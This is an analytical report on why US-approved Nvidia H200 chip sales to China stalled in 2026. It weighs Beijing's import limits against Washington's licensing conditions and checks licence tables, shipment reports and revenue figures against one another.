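On 8 July, The Information reported that Chinese officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy some H200s. Each company had to say how many it needed and why. Two unidentified people said the government was still deciding on the total, which might be below 200,000. That would be less than half of what it had reportedly approved in January. For comparison, Bloomberg noted that a single data centre can use more than 400,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips.

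According to *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026), the South China Morning Post had its own source for the government's plan. Analysts told the newspaper that Beijing wanted to relieve a temporary shortage of computing power for training while Chinese chipmakers improved their products. Shi Shenchang, a Shanghai lawyer who works on export controls, said domestic chips were unlikely to fill the gap soon.

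The reported conditions fit this interpretation. Companies had to explain why a Chinese chip would not meet their needs, and Beijing wanted them to use the H200s for training and favour Chinese processors for inference (running finished models). This would let Nvidia sell chips where Chinese ones were weakest, while protecting the part of the market where Chinese chips could compete.

Deliveries started slowly, and only a few chips had reached the mainland and Hong Kong by 14 July, when BIS head Kessler spoke to Congress. According to Quaggin, these were the first to arrive since Washington approved the sales.

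The next detailed report came on 18 August, when the Financial Times cited two people as saying that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s in recent weeks. A few other companies could soon get similar shipments. Washington had cleared the companies to buy up to 100,000 each, but Beijing wanted them to keep most of these outside the mainland to help Chinese chipmakers, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* adds that the NDRC had to approve each purchase individually. Both articles rely on the Financial Times for the deliveries, so they do not confirm each other.

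Regulators told the companies they could send the remaining chips to Hong Kong, which lies outside the mainland's customs border. BIS considers an H200 in a Hong Kong warehouse to have reached China, even though it has not yet cleared mainland customs.

### The stock in Hong Kong

Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that by November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland. Three people said China had let some chips in over the previous months, and one of them said several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. This broadly agrees with the Financial Times report, although Reuters' source may have known of it. Beijing had still not approved large-scale imports.

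Three people said small quantities had also reached the mainland through intermediaries and indirect routes, but gave no number. Chinese companies therefore had more H200s than the official import permissions suggest.

Reuters did not report how its two sources arrived at 600,000 or who owned the chips. The number is plausible because Nvidia had 700,000 in stock in December 2025, and Tom's Hardware reported in August that the company was holding around 500,000, built largely for Chinese customers. If both Reuters' sources and Kessler were right, nearly all the chips in Hong Kong must have arrived after mid-July.

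At $27,000 each, 600,000 chips would be worth about $16 billion, far more than the $2.4 billion in licensed Hopper sales to China that Nvidia reported for the quarter ending 25 October. Either Nvidia had not yet recorded most of the stock as sold, or the estimate was too high.

On 17 November Kress, by then interim chief executive, said that Nvidia was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China, according to *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne. She did not give a reason. An obvious possible reason is that Nvidia had a large stock of chips that Beijing would not let in, but the company has not confirmed this.

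### What Beijing has said about its reasons

Reuters asked Chinese ministries and agencies about the H200 for at least four reports, three in January and one in November, and none replied. In a July statement, Liu Chang, the spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said that China's position on American chip exports had been consistent and that it opposed the "politicisation, instrumentalisation, and weaponisation of technological and economic issues". In the published remarks, Liu neither acknowledged nor explained the import limits. Lutnick's account of Beijing's motives therefore rests mainly on what the government did and what people told reporters in private.

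Of Beijing's possible motives for blocking the purchases, self-reliance has the most support. Building a domestic chip industry is a long-standing goal of the Chinese government, and Bloomberg reported that officials feared a flood of American processors would hinder it. The requirement to justify not buying Chinese chips served the same goal.

Security is another likely reason. According to Bloomberg, Beijing has cited fears that American chips could pose a cybersecurity risk, and it made a similar complaint about the H20 in 2025. The January rule required American laboratory tests and information about buyers' security and customers, which would worry a government that suspected tampering or surveillance. Reuters' sources did not mention these requirements as reasons for the import limits, however, so their role is an inference.

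Beijing also had reason to fear another American reversal like those over the H20, since BIS could restore the presumption of denial for the H200. A company that built its data centres around the chip might then be unable to expand them or replace broken parts. Reuters reported that Beijing was concerned about dependence on American technology, which includes this risk, but quoted no official who mentioned it specifically.

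The restrictions may also have been a bargaining tactic. Reuters raised this possibility in January, along with the possibilities that Beijing wanted an outright ban or had not made up its mind. The approvals two weeks later, ahead of Trump's planned visit, are consistent with either bargaining or indecision. Bargaining alone would not easily explain why Beijing was still keeping most of the chips out in November.

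### Disputes over the terms

Uncertainty about whether Beijing would let the chips in made it harder for buyers and Nvidia to agree on who should carry the risk. A buyer that paid in advance could lose its money if customs turned the chips away. If Nvidia shipped before payment, it could be left with unsold chips and no refund of the 25% tariff. All About Industries' *H200 in China* describes a report that Nvidia wanted Chinese customers to pay upfront. Nvidia denied this and said it "would never ask customers to pay for products they do not receive".

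The restrictions also reduced the value of a purchase. A company that could buy 100,000 chips but bring only 10,000 into the mainland had to find somewhere to run the other 90,000. Tom's Hardware said in its headline that Hong Kong could not power them. Until it could, much of a company's allowance would be of little use for training.

When Reuters reported the January approvals, a fifth source told it that the licences were too restrictive and that customers were not yet turning them into purchase orders. The source probably meant Chinese permits, since the remark came straight after a description of Beijing's approvals. But the source may have meant the American licences, which also had demanding terms, and in that case the complaint would count against Lutnick's explanation.

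### How well the explanation fits

Lutnick's explanation fits the second half of 2026 best. By May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, but none had received any, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. In August, ByteDance and Tencent had American permission for up to ten times as many chips as they had received. A Chinese limit on imports can explain a gap that size more easily than American licensing can.

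Lutnick's claim that Beijing wanted to keep companies' investment focused on Chinese industry is less certain. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent reportedly ordered more than three million of Nvidia's less powerful RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards in the autumn, worth more than $35 billion at list price. If Beijing lets those cards in, it can hardly be determined to stop Chinese companies from spending money on Nvidia products. But the orders do not prove that Beijing will allow the cards in, and in 2025 it turned away another Nvidia card designed for China, the RTX Pro 6000D.

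The Hong Kong arrangement raises a similar problem, because a company that buys an H200 for Hong Kong still pays Nvidia for it. But the arrangement leaves mainland data centres short of chips, which Chinese makers can then supply. Beijing may have cared more about which chips those data centres used than about whether money went to Nvidia.

The lack of sales from January to April, the period Lutnick was describing, is the hardest to attribute to Beijing alone. A sale needed permission from both governments, so even if one withheld it, the other may not have granted it on terms that Nvidia would accept. At the end of January, Reuters called Beijing's hesitation "the main barrier to shipments". By April, its sources blamed disagreements over terms in both countries. Tom's Hardware also mentioned reports of a bottleneck at BIS, where Kessler was reportedly reviewing each application himself.

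Lutnick knew about at least some of the problems on the American side. On 10 February he told a hearing that the licence terms were "very detailed" and that Nvidia "must live with" them (BNN Bloomberg, *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China*, 2026). He did not mention the dispute over those terms when he blamed Beijing in April.

ByteDance's order illustrates what he left out. The company had Beijing's conditional approval by 28 January, and Washington had indicated about a week earlier that it would license the sale. But on 4 February Nvidia had still not accepted the American requirements for checking customers, according to a person cited in a Reuters story that Bloomberg Law summarised in *Nvidia Chip Sale to ByteDance Subject to US Govt Conditions* (2026). Even if Beijing had dropped all its conditions that day, ByteDance could not have received its chips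 until Nvidia and Washington agreed on the American ones.

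## The explanation that Washington's licensing held up the sales

In early February 2026 Nvidia was still negotiating the terms on which it could sell H200s to ByteDance and other companies in China, according to three people cited in The Standard's *Nvidia's AI chip sale to ByteDance hinges on conditions*. The explanation that competes with Lutnick's is that Washington's licensing held up the sales. Trump's announcement and the January rule allowed the sales in principle, but each sale still needed a licence, and the licences came late and with terms that Nvidia and its customers resisted. Even a customer with Beijing's full support could not plan a data centre around the H200 until it knew how many chips Washington would let it buy and what it would have to disclose about its users.

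Some of the evidence for this explanation comes from Lutnick, who described the terms to Congress in February, and from Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel, who testified under oath in December about how the parties had negotiated them.

### The security review

On 3 February, nearly two months after Trump's announcement, the Financial Times reported that a US national security review was still holding up H200 sales. The Standard relayed the report in *Nvidia AI chip sales to China stalled by US security review*, and another version, *Nvidia H200 Chip Sales to China Held Up by US State Department*, attributed the delay to the State Department. Reuters could not immediately verify the claim, but in a story about ByteDance the next day, it also reported that the terms were unsettled.

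Lutnick said a week later that the Commerce Department had worked out the licence terms with the State Department. State's demands therefore probably ended up in those terms, and the most disputed of them were meant to keep the chips from China's military.

The Financial Times also reported that Chinese customers were not placing orders until they knew whether they could get licences and on what conditions. This seems to conflict with the two million orders that Reuters' sources had reported in December. Those orders may have been provisional, or the customers may have later stopped ordering. Chinese officials had told the customers in January not to buy H200s unless necessary, which gave them another reason to wait besides the American review.

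The usual procedure for setting licence conditions is slow even when nobody is trying to delay it. As a former Commerce official explained in the ByteDance story, Commerce circulates a pending licence to the other departments with proposed conditions. Once they agree, it may send the conditions to the applicant to check whether the company can accept them. The applicant may suggest changes, but the departments must agree to those too. An exporter that finds the terms unworkable must either go through another round of review or take a licence it cannot use.

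### What Nvidia and its customers objected to

The best-documented dispute was over "know your customer" (KYC) checks, which would have required Chinese cloud companies to screen customers who rented their computing power.

Nvidia said publicly that it was an intermediary between the US government and the customers who would have to comply with the license conditions. "We aren't able to accept or reject license conditions on our own," a spokesperson told Reuters. The spokesperson added that know-your-customer checks were important but "not the issue", and that conditions had to be "commercially practical" or the market would move to foreign suppliers.

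Teter's testimony supports the first part of that statement better than the second. Evans (2026) reports in *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* that Representative Ro Khanna asked Teter about a proposal, attributed to Nvidia, to apply some of the screening only to purchases of $1 billion or more. Teter could not recall the final threshold. He said that more detailed checks on smaller users could lead cloud companies to reject the terms, so the know-your-customer (KYC) requirements were at least part of the problem.

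If the $1 billion threshold applied to chip purchases, it would have exempted any order below about 37,000 H200s at the $27,000 price reported in December. If it applied to customers renting computing power, few would ever have reached it. A cloud company has a good commercial reason to want such an exemption, since small customers cost money to check and bring in little revenue. But officials had reason to refuse, because someone acting for the military could stay below the threshold.

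The customers helped draft the terms. Around early 2026, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, sent proposed security conditions to Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter. Teter passed them to Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu, and combined their edits into one position. At Kessler's request, he then joined a call between US agencies to explain what the companies wanted. This account comes from the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026).

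In its heading for this part, the committee claimed that Chinese military companies "helped write" American security conditions. Alibaba and Tencent are on the Pentagon's list of such companies, and they or their peers did edit a draft, but the committee did not specify in its summary which edits the agencies accepted. The two Republican chairmen who questioned Teter were critics of Nvidia. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel* (2026), they cited Nvidia's help to Alibaba in negotiating the conditions as a reason to investigate further.

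They complain that officials were too accommodating, but the same testimony helps explain the delay. The conditions had to go from BIS to Nvidia, then to several Chinese companies and back, before the agencies could consider the changes. According to Evans, Kessler wanted one set of terms for everyone. That would have saved time on later licences, but it probably meant one company's objection could delay the rest.

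### Lutnick's testimony of 10 February

On 10 February, six days after Reuters reported that Nvidia had not accepted the licence terms, Lutnick told Congress that the company "must live with" them, as though the negotiation was over. Teter's testimony casts doubt on whether the terms were ever that fixed, though he dated Kessler's draft only to around early 2026. If Kessler consulted the companies before the hearing, the terms Lutnick defended may already have included some of their edits. If he consulted them afterwards, BIS was still negotiating terms that Lutnick had called final.

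At the hearing, Lutnick deferred to Trump when asked whether he trusted the Chinese to respect the limits on how they used the chips, and again when asked about the decision to allow the sales. He said Trump and the secretary of state managed relations with China and his department followed their lead, according to BNN Bloomberg. He then brought up China's use of critical minerals and rare earths as a weapon, which he said was also for the president to resolve.

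Washington was still deciding the terms of the sales in early March. Bloomberg Law's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026) cited people familiar with the matter who said officials were discussing a cap of 75,000 H200s for each Chinese company, with AMD's comparable chips counting towards it. Alibaba and ByteDance had each reportedly been ready to order more than 200,000, so the cap would have cut their purchases by over 60%. The prospect of such a cut gave companies reason to reconsider whether to build data centres around the H200, regardless of Beijing's position.

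### The backlog at BIS

On 10 April, twelve days before Lutnick's Senate testimony, Bloomberg published an investigation of BIS based on interviews with more than 20 anonymous sources. Its full text is in TTNews' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*. The investigation describes an agency with fewer experienced staff, more work and unusually tight control from the top.

BIS handles more than a hundred licences a day, many of them routine. Earlier under secretaries rarely weighed in on individual applications, and the regulations give the under secretary a defined role only in appeals. Several people said that Kessler had insisted since 2025 on being able to review and veto nearly every licence, and that he had a computer system for doing so. At three minutes each, a hundred applications would take him five hours a day. People familiar with the matter said that when companies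 complained about delays, he told them to call him to get a licence approved.

According to Bloomberg's sources, Lutnick also often demanded the final word and had delayed chip licences, among other things. The sources did not say whether the delayed licences included any for H200 sales to China. If they did, Lutnick was partly responsible for a delay that he blamed entirely on Beijing.

Nearly a fifth of the 218 staff in the Export Administration, the part of BIS that handles applications, had left since March 2024. The departures included at least 15 licensing officers and the director responsible for semiconductor licences. BIS received a 23% budget increase for fiscal 2026, but most of the new money was for enforcement jobs. From late February, the war in Iran also took up much of senior officials' attention.

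According to the investigation, BIS processed about 25% fewer licences in 2025 than in 2024, and licences to export chips to allies such as Canada and Japan took an average of 76 days in the first half of 2025. The average processing time in fiscal 2023 was 38 days.

Commerce Department spokespeople declined to comment, but an unnamed person familiar with BIS's operations called the accounts of Lutnick's involvement false and said that closer political control had not caused a backlog. The fall in processed licences was due partly to a 43-day government shutdown and partly to a 15% drop in applications.

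The fall in applications and the shutdown could together account for the whole drop. With 15% fewer applications and 43 lost days, BIS would have processed about 0.85 × 322/365, or 75%, of the previous year's total. This assumes that the shutdown stopped all licensing and did not cause the fall in applications. The shutdown cannot explain the 76-day waits, however, because it did not begin until October. A more likely cause is an order early in the administration to suspend licensing. One of Bloomberg's sources said the suspension lasted for months.

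The 76-day figure comes from members of the Semiconductor Industry Association, which was campaigning for faster licensing. It covers chips for allied countries, while the 38-day average appears to cover all licences. Teter was a longtime member of the association's board and helped direct its lobbying, according to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales*.

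Bloomberg listed Nvidia's bid to sell to China among BIS's new tasks but did not say that the backlog was why no H200s had arrived. Tom's Hardware's *Approvals for Nvidia and AMD AI chip exports to China stall* drew that conclusion, writing that processing delays "now appear to be the reason why". In 2025, the same site's *Nvidia H20 GPUs reportedly caught up* had already reported that licensing delays were stalling shipments of hundreds of thousands of chips to China.

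The evidence does not fully support this conclusion. BIS expected the January rule to bring about 100 extra applications a year, roughly one day's work for an agency that processed nearly 38,000 in fiscal 2023. Officials could easily have prioritized applications for a deal the president himself had announced. Nvidia could also reach those officials more easily than most exporters could. CBS's sources said Teter spoke with government officials, including Lutnick, several times a day.

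BIS seems to have moved quickly in at least one case. Washington told Nvidia around 21 January, about a week after the new rule took effect, that it would approve ByteDance's licence. The delay that followed was over the licence's conditions. Nvidia said in March that it had orders and export licences for several Chinese customers, according to Tom's Hardware. If so, pending applications cannot explain why those customers had received no chips by Lutnick's April hearing.

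### Kessler's later pressure to approve sales

By the autumn, Kessler was reportedly trying to speed up the sales. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, published in November, cites three people who said he had pressed staff in the preceding months to approve H200 exports more quickly. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official*, two of them said he had in some cases told staff to approve exports over other departments' objections. Stanciuc had not independently verified the report and includes no reply from the Commerce Department.

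This is consistent with the April investigation. Both describe an official with unusual personal control over individual licences, who could hold back an application or speed it up. They cover different months, and neither explains whether Kessler changed his mind, received new instructions or had favoured the H200 sales throughout.

The November report weakens the licensing explanation for the second half of the year. If BIS was rushing approvals through, slow licensing is a poor explanation for the hundreds of thousands of H200s then reportedly sitting in Hong Kong. The report also suggests that other departments still had objections, so their doubts in February were probably more than a formality.

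### Caution, understaffing and bargaining

These reports describe several kinds of delay, which would need different remedies. For example, hiring more licensing officers would not have settled an argument about whether ByteDance had to identify its smaller customers.

There is good evidence that caution slowed Washington's licensing in the first three months of 2026. The State Department's review, the customer checks and the proposed cap are all consistent with concern about where the chips would go. The White House also defended slower licensing in general as deliberate. Its spokesman Kush Desai told Bloomberg that the days of "lackadaisically rubberstamping" such decisions had ended when Trump took office. But the State Department's caution did not amount to a refusal, since Washington was willing to license ByteDance by late January.

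There is strong evidence that BIS as a whole is understaffed, but only weak evidence that this delayed H200 licenses. The loss of the semiconductor licensing director may have mattered, because replacing that person's knowledge takes longer than prioritizing an application. However, no one in Bloomberg's investigation described an H200 application waiting for a licensing officer.

Bargaining with Nvidia and its customers over the license conditions is the best-supported cause of the delay. Reuters reported the bargaining at the time, Nvidia partly acknowledged it, and Teter later confirmed under oath that he had relayed the customers' edits. This cause is hard to separate from the agencies' caution, because their security concerns produced the conditions and the bargaining was about how far to relax them.

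Trump and Huang also bargained over the government's share of the proceeds, but too early to explain the missing deliveries. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026) reports that Huang told lawmakers in December 2026 that Trump had first asked for 50%, that he had countered with 15%, and that they had settled on 25%. Trump announced the 25% figure on 8 December 2025, before BIS changed its rule. Collecting the money may still have added some delay, since the chips had to pass through the United States. The government had reason to insist on a binding charge, as Teter testified that Nvidia had paid nothing on its small H20 shipments in 2025 because no law required it to.

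Washington might also have held back licences as leverage over Beijing. Lutnick's remarks about rare earths show that he saw the chips as part of a wider negotiation, and Bloomberg expected chip access to come up when Trump met Xi. The two had planned to meet in April but postponed the summit until May because of the war. In February, one of Reuters' sources thought at least some chips would probably reach China by the original date, which would make sense if both governments wanted something to show for the summit. None of this is direct evidence that anyone in Washington delayed a licence to gain leverage.

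### Where the two explanations meet

Washington and Beijing could each block a sale, and for much of early 2026 both still had conditions to settle.

| 2026 | Washington | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| January | Changed its rule and offered ByteDance a licence with conditions | Told customs agents to keep H200s out, then conditionally approved some purchases |
| February | Still negotiating conditions with Nvidia | Still deciding its own conditions |
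| March and April | Discussed a cap per customer; Nvidia said it had some licences | Had given its approval, according to Huang; was blocking purchases, according to Lutnick |
| May | Had licensed about ten companies | Had not said whether it would allow imports |
| July to November | Rushed approvals, according to The Information | Let in small quantities |

The delays could also have reinforced each other, even if neither government intended to stall the sales. Chinese officials had little reason to settle how many H200s a company could import while Washington was discussing a cap, and American officials could take their time licensing sales to a customer that Beijing might not allow to buy.

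In mid-May, TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026) attributed the stalled shipments to both American export rules and Beijing's security concerns. By then, Washington had mostly settled whether to grant licences for the largest customers, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com. A missing licence therefore could not explain why these companies held back, although Washington's terms could still have deterred them.

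The explanations conflict over what the Chinese companies wanted. In Lutnick's account, they were eager to buy and only their own government stopped them. In the licensing account, they held back partly because they disliked the American terms. Teter's testimony suggests that both are partly right. Alibaba and ByteDance edited a draft of the conditions, which they would hardly have done if they thought Beijing had ruled out the purchase for good or if they had been willing to buy on any terms.

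Nvidia said in March that it had licences and orders. If that was right, the lack of deliveries by the time Lutnick testified on 22 April is evidence of a Chinese block, unless the licence terms were so strict that customers would not go through with their orders. But five weeks was a short time to bring chips from Taiwan to the United States, test them and send them on to China, so some orders may still have been going through that process.

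## What the records show was licensed, sold and shipped

David Peters, the Commerce Department's assistant secretary for export enforcement, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 24 February 2026 that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). He spoke two months before Lutnick's Senate hearing. Tom's Hardware attributed Peters's statement to Lutnick, apparently by mistake.

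Peters was answering Representative Sydney Kamlager-Dove, a Democrat, who had asked how many H200s had approval for sale. The zero in the headline is the number sold, not the number approved. Lutnick gave Coons the same kind of answer in April.

The February figure of zero is credible because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had changed its rule only six weeks earlier, and Nvidia was still negotiating the licence terms at the start of the month.

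### Huang's claim and Coons's letter

On 17 March, Huang said Nvidia had approvals from the US and Chinese governments and was restarting production for China. The company said it had orders and licences for several Chinese customers. Both statements could be true even if Nvidia had not yet delivered any chips.

Later evidence supports what Huang said about Washington's approval more than what he said about Beijing's. BIS records confirm that BIS had licensed large sales by May. But in its outlook that month for the quarter ending 26 July, Nvidia assumed no revenue from China for data-centre computing products. A company with firm orders and permission from both governments would normally expect some revenue within four months.

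Coons wrote to Lutnick at the end of April because he could not reconcile the two men's statements. In the letter, which his office published on 5 May, he asked how many H200s the department had licensed for China, how many more it planned to license and how many had been shipped. He had asked Lutnick the first two questions at the hearing. He requested a reply within a week, or by about 7 May.

By 11 May, a few days after that deadline, BIS had a written summary of its licensing decisions on the H200 and AMD's MI325X, which answered his first question. The first detailed public account of those decisions came from the other chamber of Congress six months later.

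### The licence tables

The US government normally keeps export licence applications confidential. The Export Control Reform Act allows Congress to publish them if secrecy would be against the national interest, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to do so on 19 November, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Its chairman, Florida Republican Brian Mast, then released the BIS tables.

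Between December 2025 and May 2026, companies applied to send 3,444,160 units of the two chips to China. BIS approved 879,868 of them across 21 applications. These exact figures appear in J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026), an automated news report, and match the rounded figures in the House Foreign Affairs Committee's press release.

Many headlines about the release did mention both manufacturers, but it is easy to take the total for a count of H200s. AMD accounts for at least a third of it. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) gives the quantities for the main buyers:

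| Buyer | Nvidia chips approved | AMD chips approved |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Tencent | 75,000 | 75,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | none listed |
| Baidu (search and AI) | 43,000 | none listed |
| BYD (cars) | 4,000 | none listed |
| DiDi (ride-hailing) | none listed | 75,000 |
| Kuaishou (short videos) | none listed | 75,000 |
| **Total for these buyers** | **272,000** | **300,000** |

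Other buyers account for the remaining 307,868 chips. Some of those must be Nvidia's, because Reuters named the online retailer JD.com among the companies cleared to buy H200s. The number of approved chips that are Nvidia's is therefore between 272,000 and 579,868.

The number 75,000 appears seven times in the table. Bloomberg reported in early March that US officials were discussing the same number as a limit per Chinese company, so they evidently adopted some kind of cap. Bloomberg had reported that AMD's chips would count towards the limit, but ByteDance and Tencent were each allowed 75,000 chips from Nvidia and another 75,000 from AMD. The AMD licences were for wholly owned subsidiaries, Beijing Zitiao Network Technology for ByteDance and Oriental Power Holdings for Tencent. BIS must have applied the cap either to each legal entity or to each manufacturer's chips, and both versions are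 looser than the one Bloomberg described.

### How much BIS turned down

BIS approved about 26% of the chips that companies applied to export. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, told CNBC that this suggested officials were not approving everything "willy nilly", Inquisitr reported.

But the percentage is a poor measure of strictness, because an applicant who expects a cut has a reason to ask for too much. Alibaba received approval for 75,000 of the 950,000 chips it requested, according to ServerNews' *Власти США разрешили продать ИИ-ускорители Tencent, Baidu и Alibaba* (2026), a Russian report based on Bloomberg's. In December, Alibaba had reportedly been ready to order just over 200,000. BIS may also have still been considering applications for some of the 2.6 million chips it had not approved by 11 May.

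The total may count some of the demand twice. J News Network reports Nvidia applied on 19 December to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone, 11 days after Trump's announcement and almost four weeks before BIS changed its rule. But ServerNews says BIS approved Tencent's requests in full, which cannot be true of an application for 445,000. Nvidia may have replaced it with a smaller one that fitted under the cap, and Bloomberg may have counted only the replacement. If so, the 3.4 million overstates what Chinese companies wanted at any one time.

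The licensing was fairly generous relative to Nvidia's supply, which is a better basis for comparison. The company reportedly had 700,000 H200s in stock in December. By May, BIS had approved the export of at least 39% of that number (272,000 chips) and possibly as much as 83%.

### How much of this came before the hearing

The committee's total covers the period up to 11 May, 19 days after Lutnick testified, so it does not show how many licences BIS had issued by 22 April.

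Some of the approvals certainly came earlier if Nvidia's statement in March was true. BIS had probably approved hundreds of thousands of chips by the hearing on 22 April, but this is an estimate, and it includes AMD's chips. At an even pace from 15 January, when the new rule took effect, BIS would have approved more than four-fifths of the total, or over 700,000 chips, before the hearing. An even pace is unlikely, though, because Nvidia and the government were still arguing about terms in February, and officials were still discussing the cap in March. Officials may also have hurried some approvals through in time for the summit between Trump and Xi in May.

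The tables are much clearer about deliveries, listing the approved transactions as "Approved, not shipped". Nearly three weeks after Lutnick told the Senate that China had bought no H200s, his department's confidential records still showed no shipments under these licences.

Evidence from outside the department is consistent with Lutnick's testimony. Reuters reported in mid-May that Washington had cleared about ten companies to buy the chip and that none had received any. Nvidia's first fiscal quarter ended on 26 April, four days after the hearing, and Kress said in May that the H200 had not yet generated any revenue from China.

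Even specialists sometimes treat approvals as deliveries. After the release, Chris McGuire, a former US official who works on technology competition with China, complained about the share of "the AI chips sent to China" that had gone to companies on the Pentagon's list (AsiaOne, *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China*, 2026, a Reuters report). His percentage came from the approvals, and none of the approved chips had shipped by the date of the tables.

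### The first shipments

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee on 14 July that shipments had begun. He spoke of "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Quaggin quotes Kessler more fully, as saying there had been "very few shipments against licenses for H200s and equivalents" and calling the quantity "trivial". "Equivalents" would include AMD's MI325X, so he was probably describing both Nvidia's and AMD's shipments.

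Kessler did not give a number in public. He said the department had given Congress a confidential list of H200 applications and their status. That may have been the list the committee published in November, or a later version.

ServerNews puts H200 sales to China at 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue for the quarter that ended on 26 July. Nvidia (2026) reported data-centre revenue of $89.0 billion for that quarter, so the Chinese sales came to about $900 million. At $27,000 a chip, the price that Reuters' sources gave in December, this is about 33,000 chips. Because the 1% is rounded, the true number could be between about 16,000 and 49,000.

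Few people would call $900 million trivial, but Kessler may have been comparing the shipments with the 880,000 chips his bureau had approved, of which 33,000 is less than 4%. Alternatively, most of the chips may have shipped in the 12 days between his testimony and the end of the quarter. The Financial Times reported on 18 August that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s "in recent weeks", which supports the second explanation.

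BIS also kept issuing licences. On the day Kessler testified, Reuters reported that a unit of the telecoms equipment maker ZTE and two other Chinese companies were among the latest to get approval for Nvidia and AMD chips. The total of 879,868 dates from May, and the total approved by the autumn was therefore higher.

Later licences might also explain why the sources differ on the size of each company's allowance. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, gives it as up to 100,000 chips, while the largest Nvidia approvals in the May tables are for 75,000. BIS may have raised the cap over the summer, or the sources for the August reports may have been giving a round number.

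### The sales Nvidia recorded and the halt

On 17 November, Kress told investors that Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper data-centre products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. That was Nvidia's best quarter for these sales and the last before they stopped. They made up 2.2% of its $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter. Rasgon described the H200 shipments as "a rounding error" compared with the size of the market.

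Inquisitr reports that customers in China and Hong Kong accounted for about 9.5% of Nvidia's revenue, which would be about $11 billion. Licensed Hopper chips made up a little over a fifth of that, so any count of H200s leaves out most of what Nvidia earns from Chinese customers.

Kress then said Nvidia was no longer shipping the licensed chips and that its forecast did not include any. She did not say when the shipments stopped. The forecast covers the quarter that began on 26 October, and Nvidia would presumably have included any chips it sold in the first three weeks. The sales therefore probably ended by late October, before Huang resigned and Congress published the licence tables.

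AsiaOne noted that she also did not say whether the halt was permanent. Harvey Jones, whom Nvidia had just appointed as its first chair, came closest to giving a reason. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that he said the board recognised that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace". He could have meant Beijing's import limits, the growing hostility to the trade in Washington, or both.

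After the committee's release, Nvidia repeated that it had stopped shipping H200s to China "despite receiving some licenses". Its spokesperson John Rizzo told CNBC that the licensing process had lasted more than half a year, with "strict conditions and limited volumes". In its statement, AMD discussed its compliance with export law but did not say how many MI325X chips, if any, it had delivered.

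Officials are still asking what reached China. EconoTimes reported on 19 November that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had subpoenaed Nvidia to find out whether its advanced chips had got there and whether the company had misled investors. The day before, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, announced that Lutnick and Huang had agreed to testify.

### How many chips $2.4 billion buys

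Dividing Nvidia's revenue by a price gives a rough number of chips, which can then be checked against the other reports. At the December price of $27,000,

$$\frac{\$2{,}400{,}000{,}000}{\$27{,}000} \approx 89{,}000 \text{ chips}$$

The price is the weak point of this estimate. It comes from anonymous sources and dates from before the licence terms and the 25% tariff took effect. In October a Chinese university listed H200s at a little over $60,000 each, and at that price $2.4 billion would buy only about 38,000. Nvidia probably received less than the university's price, which may include a reseller's margin, so the true number is more likely above 38,000 than below it. Kress's category, "Hopper data centre products", could also include other Hopper chips or complete servers, either of which would reduce the number of H200s.

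| Measure | Number of H200s |
|---|---|
| BIS approvals for Nvidia by 11 May | 272,000 to 579,868 |
| Nvidia's sales in the quarter to 26 July, at $27,000 each | about 33,000 |
| Nvidia's sales in the quarter to 25 October, at $27,000 each | about 89,000 |
| Reported deliveries to the mainland | about 10,000 each to several companies |
| Reported stock in Hong Kong in November | about 600,000 |

The two quarters' sales total about 122,000 chips, less than half the lowest possible number that BIS had approved for Nvidia by May.

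The two quarters' revenue fits less well with the reported deliveries. At $27,000 a chip, it would equal 122,000 chips, enough for 12 companies at 10,000 each, but Reuters' sources spoke of "several". Nvidia's customers may have bought chips that stayed in Hong Kong, as Beijing reportedly wanted, or Nvidia may have charged much more than $27,000. At the university's price, the revenue would equal about 53,000 chips, enough for a little over five companies.

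The reported stock of 600,000 chips in Hong Kong is the hardest figure to reconcile with the others. Nvidia would have needed US licences to send the chips there, but BIS cannot have approved that many for Nvidia by 11 May, even if every chip for the unnamed buyers was an H200. The stock is also about five times what Nvidia appears to have sold to China in the two quarters.

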